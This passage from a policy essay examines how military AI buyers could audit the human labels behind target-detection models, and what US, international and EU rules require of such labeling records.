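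If the second group gets the original schema and instructions, the buyer is testing only the labelers. Asking the group to describe some frames in their own words would test the categories too, because someone might write "farmer with hoe" where the schema offers only "armed" and "unarmed". The buyer should also write down what counts as a correct answer before the check begins. Otherwise the result could be as hard to interpret as the 90% accuracy reported for Lavender.

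### Finding out what was there

To settle which group is right, somebody has to know what the man was carrying. An army could stage the scene by having people walk beside a field with rifles, hoes and tripods while a drone films them from its usual height. If the model marked none of 300 men with shouldered tools as "armed", the buyer could be 95% confident that the false alarm rate for scenes like these was below 1%. But if soldiers play the farmers, the result may not apply to real farmers, who may carry a hoe differently.

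Military operations also provide facts to check some labels against, for example when a patrol searches a man whom a drone has filmed. Patrols mostly search people who already look suspicious, so their records would show many false alarms but few missed rifles. Damaged buildings are easier to inspect afterward. An army that gained access to a town could check whether satellite labels had understated the damage, as they seem to have done after hurricanes. No inspection can establish whether a man was "hostile" if the buyer has never defined the word.

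### Training the model again under another rule

A vendor that has kept each labeler's answers can train separate versions of the same model on labels set by majority vote, on labels set by an any-flag rule, and on the answers of each group of labelers. It can then run all the versions on new footage, which doesn't need labels. If the majority version marks 900 men in 10,000 frames as "armed" and the any-flag version marks 1,800, the buyer learns how many classifications depend on the rule.

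Two versions trained under the same rule will also differ a little because training involves chance, so the vendor should train at least one version twice. If the repeated versions disagreed on 1% of frames and the versions with different rules on 9%, most of the difference would come from the rules. Retraining a small detector is affordable. Retraining a large language model is expensive, but a developer could retrain just the preference model and compare its scores. These comparisons would not expose assumptions that all the labelers share or that came from pretraining.

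A buyer who rents a finished language model can't do any of this and has to test the model by varying its inputs. The buyer could submit the same patrol report twice, changing only the villagers' names, and see whether the threat assessment changes. If it does, the buyer has found a bias but can't tell whether it came from raters or from pretraining.

### Records of the labelers and their instructions

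Written records make the other checks easier. In 2018 Bender and Friedman proposed that every language dataset come with a "data statement" that includes a description of its annotators. For a military dataset, the statement could cover how many labelers there were, which languages they spoke, what places and equipment they knew, how they were paid and what they thought the work was for. It should also include every version of the instructions, the client's rulings on doubtful cases and the rule for combining different labelers' answers.

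The records could include how often each labeler chose "armed" on a shared set of doubtful frames. Age, sex and race would add little. A few personal details can identify someone in an office of 150 people, so the vendor should label the records with codes and store the names separately.

These records will matter more as agencies share data. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, orders the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to set up joint exchanges for AI data and models. An agency that receives labels through such an exchange may never have met the labelers or seen their instructions.

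### What American rules require

Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is the main Pentagon policy on weapons that can select and engage targets on their own. It requires realistic testing, legal reviews, "deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias" and data sources that relevant staff can audit. It does not mention labels or labelers. An auditor could argue that "data sources" includes labeling records, but a vendor might provide only a list of the drones that supplied the footage.

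The Defense Department's adopted principle on bias is weaker than the one the Defense Innovation Board, a Pentagon advisory body, proposed in 2019. The board wanted the department to "avoid" unintended bias that would inadvertently harm people. The department changed "avoid" to "minimize" and dropped the reference to harm.

The directive also defines a failure as a system's inability to perform as intended or designed. If developers deliberately counted civil defense workers as "militants", a model that identified them as such would arguably be performing as designed. A modified weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially. That list does not include a change of labelers or labeling instructions, although either could change whom the model identifies as a target. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive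 the senior review in urgent cases.

Many systems that depend on contested labels never reach this review. The directive excludes systems that are not weapons, and it exempts weapons from senior review if an operator chooses the targets. Software that only suggests names to an officer would probably avoid the review whether or not it counts as a weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software should count as a weapon system in its own right if it combines sensor data and selects targets.

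The Department of Defense (2025) lists the directive among the relevant policies in its guidebook on testing autonomous systems during development. The directive requires tests of whether AI can be "rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". A detector usually needs new labels for new data, and people may have to produce them in a hurry.

NSPM-11 ordered an updated directive within 90 days, or by early September. In July, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) described the update as pending, and the department does not appear to have published it since. A Senate committee has approved provisions on the subject (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026), so Congress may add its own requirements.

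The memorandum mentions "labeling systems" only in its definition of the "AI technology stack". Agencies must secure the stack, and the intelligence agencies must study the stacks of other countries. American analysts are therefore supposed to find out how foreign militaries label data, but no provision tells agencies to examine who labels their own data.

NSPM-11 also forbids national security agencies to develop or use AI that would "embed ideological bias", but it doesn't define the term. An official could apply it to a classifier that treats pious Muslim phrases as signs of extremism, or to a chatbot that recommends diplomacy too often. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies, so a vendor has a strong reason to guess which meaning the agency intends.

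The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) sets more detailed rules for civilian purchases of language models. The rules also apply to the military departments, but are only encouraged for national security systems, which are exempt. They would normally cover a model that helps with payroll, but would not cover one built into a weapon. Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Raters who prefer confident answers would not cause a breach of this rule, because they don't intend to encode such judgments.

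Agencies may ask vendors for the results of bias tests, including tests with paired prompts. They may also ask about any training or development that took place abroad, by type of activity and country. This second question is the closest the rules come to covering labelers. An agency might learn that people in Kenya rated a model's responses, but not how many did so or what instructions they followed. If all the raters worked in the United States, the vendor would have nothing to report about them.

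### Weapons reviews and the European exemption

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, requires a state that acquires or develops a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article does not prescribe a method or mention data. Britain and Ukraine are bound by the protocol. The United States has not joined it but reviews its weapons under its own policy.

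A lawyer can hardly judge whether a weapon distinguishes civilians from fighters without knowing how its makers instructed labelers to tell them apart. That is a good reason to include the labeling schema and instructions in every legal review of a weapon. This helps less with software that only recommends targets, because governments may not treat it as a weapon or a means of warfare and so may not review it.

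The European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk civilian systems to manage how they label their data and to describe their labeling procedures in the technical documentation. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, but that exemption would not cover a detector sold to both an army and a civilian border agency. If the civilian use counted as high-risk, the vendor would have to write the documentation, and the army could ask for a copy.

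### Research on bias in military AI

In a 2025 report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Laura Bruun and Marta Bo examine how biased systems could undermine the law of war's rules on distinguishing civilians from fighters, weighing civilian harm and taking precautions before an attack. Wrongly labeling a farmer "armed" could affect all three, because a commander who believed the label would also leave the farmer out of the estimate of civilian casualties.

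*Does Military AI Have Gender?*, Katherine Chandler's 2021 report for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), argues that assumptions about men and women can enter a system at any stage from design to use. For example, labelers who see a group of young men as fighters and a similar group of women as civilians would pass that distinction on to a detector trained on their labels. Arthur Holland Michel's *Known Unknowns*, also published by UNIDIR in 2021, covers the gap between the data a military system learns from and what it encounters in war.

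In 2021, the ICRC went further than checking data and recommended that states ban autonomous weapons that target people. Under such a ban, no weapon could attack someone on its own because of a label like "hostile", but an officer could still see that label on a screen and act on it. These are legal and policy arguments, not measurements of bias in a model that an army has used.

### What labelers could be told

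Labelers' groups such as Kenya's Data Labelers Association campaign for better pay and working conditions. Dias, a Brazilian journalist, argues that workers should also know who their clients are. On the platforms she studied, projects often had only a nickname. One, called "Spoofy Doo", paid Egyptians $50 to record videos that imitated security camera footage, and she could not find out who wanted them. The sociologist Milagros Miceli told her that all workers should know who they work for.

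Disclosure would help auditors as well as workers. Because the training materials were confidential, Dias learned how Appen's workers checked posts for Meta only by contacting them directly and joining groups where they helped one another. Appen's terms forbid workers to discuss confidential information in outside chats. Labelers know which instructions confused them and which doubtful cases they guessed at. If a confidentiality agreement stops them from telling an auditor, it also hides faults in the data from the buyer.

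Vendors are unlikely to push for openness themselves. Dias cites research by the Dutch nonprofit SOMO, which found that a single technology company could account for 48% of a data firm's profits. A military client could tell labelers that a task is for military use without naming the program or the country. People like Kauffman could then refuse before they labeled anything.

### Secrecy and speed

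Military secrecy is the most serious objection to open records, because an enemy could use the labeling schema and instructions to hide from the software. That justifies keeping the records from the public, but a cleared auditor who works for neither the vendor nor the program could still see them. Some facts, such as the number of labelers and whether any had lived in the region, would be of little use to an enemy.

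In *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, Lawrence (2026) reports on a Pentagon memo that attributes "dysfunction" to outdated classification and declassification procedures. The department now wants to try AI for this work. If the software learns from officials' past decisions about what to keep secret, those decisions are labels too, and the model would pick up any excess caution in them.

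Vendors object that their instructions and quality checks are trade secrets. Under the budget office's rules for language models, agencies should avoid demanding sensitive technical data, such as a model's weights, where practicable. But labeling instructions are usually less valuable than weights, and a buyer who paid for them has a fair claim to see them. The buyer has the most leverage before signing the contract, when it can require the vendor to deliver the separate answers and the instructions.

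A buyer may have little leverage later. Toh and Mullins (2026) write in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that the military mostly rents its AI, which limits its capacity to oversee the models and the data behind them. For example, Palantir owns the Maven Smart System, the platform that grew out of Project Maven, although taxpayers funded its development. Toh and Mullins want the government to rebuild its own expertise, particularly in the data that models learn from, and accept that this would be slower and more expensive at first.

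The need for speed is a stronger reason to skip some checks than others. Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, treat it as common knowledge that battlefield technology changes faster than militaries can keep up with. If a new type of drone appears on Monday, a unit may need an updated detector by Friday, too soon for staged flights or several rounds of training. But keeping every answer the labelers give causes no delay, and five people could relabel 1,000 frames in little more than a working day, even after the detector was in use. The way farmers carry their tools also changes much more slowly than military drones do, so a buyer has time to check the labels applied to people before the next update.
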